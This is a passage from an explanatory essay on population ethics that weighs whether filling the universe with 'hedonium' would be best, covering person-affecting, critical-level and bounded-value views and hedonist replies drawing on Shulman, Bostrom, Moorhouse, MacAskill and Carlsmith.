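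Shulman and Bostrom also recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty imply that we should give all resources to super-beneficiaries, even if we think this is probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better not to.

### Rejecting the total view

A more direct way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that adding happy beings makes the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people. If he is right, we have no duty to create hedonium, and we have a duty not to create it if doing so would harm existing people.

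Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, since those people don't exist yet. A weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight but still counts future ones, avoids this result. But the extra weight may not be enough if *k* is large. If existing people count a thousand times as much as new ones, hedonium that scores 9,000 still takes priority. Neither version settles what to do once hedonium exists, because its minds would then be existing beings too.

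On critical-level views, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, so the value of hedonium depends on whether the loop is one long life or many short ones. If each one-second pass is a separate life with 10 units of welfare and the threshold is 50, every pass makes the world worse by 40 units.

Value may also have an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people who get most of their resources from our solar system. A total utilitarian would give it up for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If the limit is low enough, the common-sense utopia might already have most of the possible value, so the gamble would be foolish.

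However, if we put separate limits on the total value of good things and the total badness of bad things, a small amount of suffering can cancel an enormous amount of happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if one star system of happiness gets halfway to the limit, one star system of suffering among 10²² happy ones could stop a future from being mostly great. A builder with this view could hardly risk making hedonium, since even a mixture of designs that was 99% happy would contain far too much suffering.

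A smaller change would be to keep the total view but count pleasure only when it is part of something like a human life. The forum essay's author says they would worry less about utilitarians who adopted this rule. But the rule needs a justification, and if pleasure matters only as part of a life, something else about lives may matter too. The rule might also exclude the pleasures of some animals, which most utilitarians would not accept.

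### Accepting the conclusion

Some people will accept that the best possible universe would be full of hedonium. Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, says he has defended hedonium against people who sneer at it. A hedonist might add that we would expect any species to be reluctant to be replaced, so our reluctance isn't evidence about which future is better.

A hedonist can believe that real hedonium would be a million times as good as ordinary life and still refuse to build any proposed design, because none is more likely to be happy than to suffer. If they build one anyway and the definition is wrong, they lose everything they were trying to maximise, including whatever happiness already existed.
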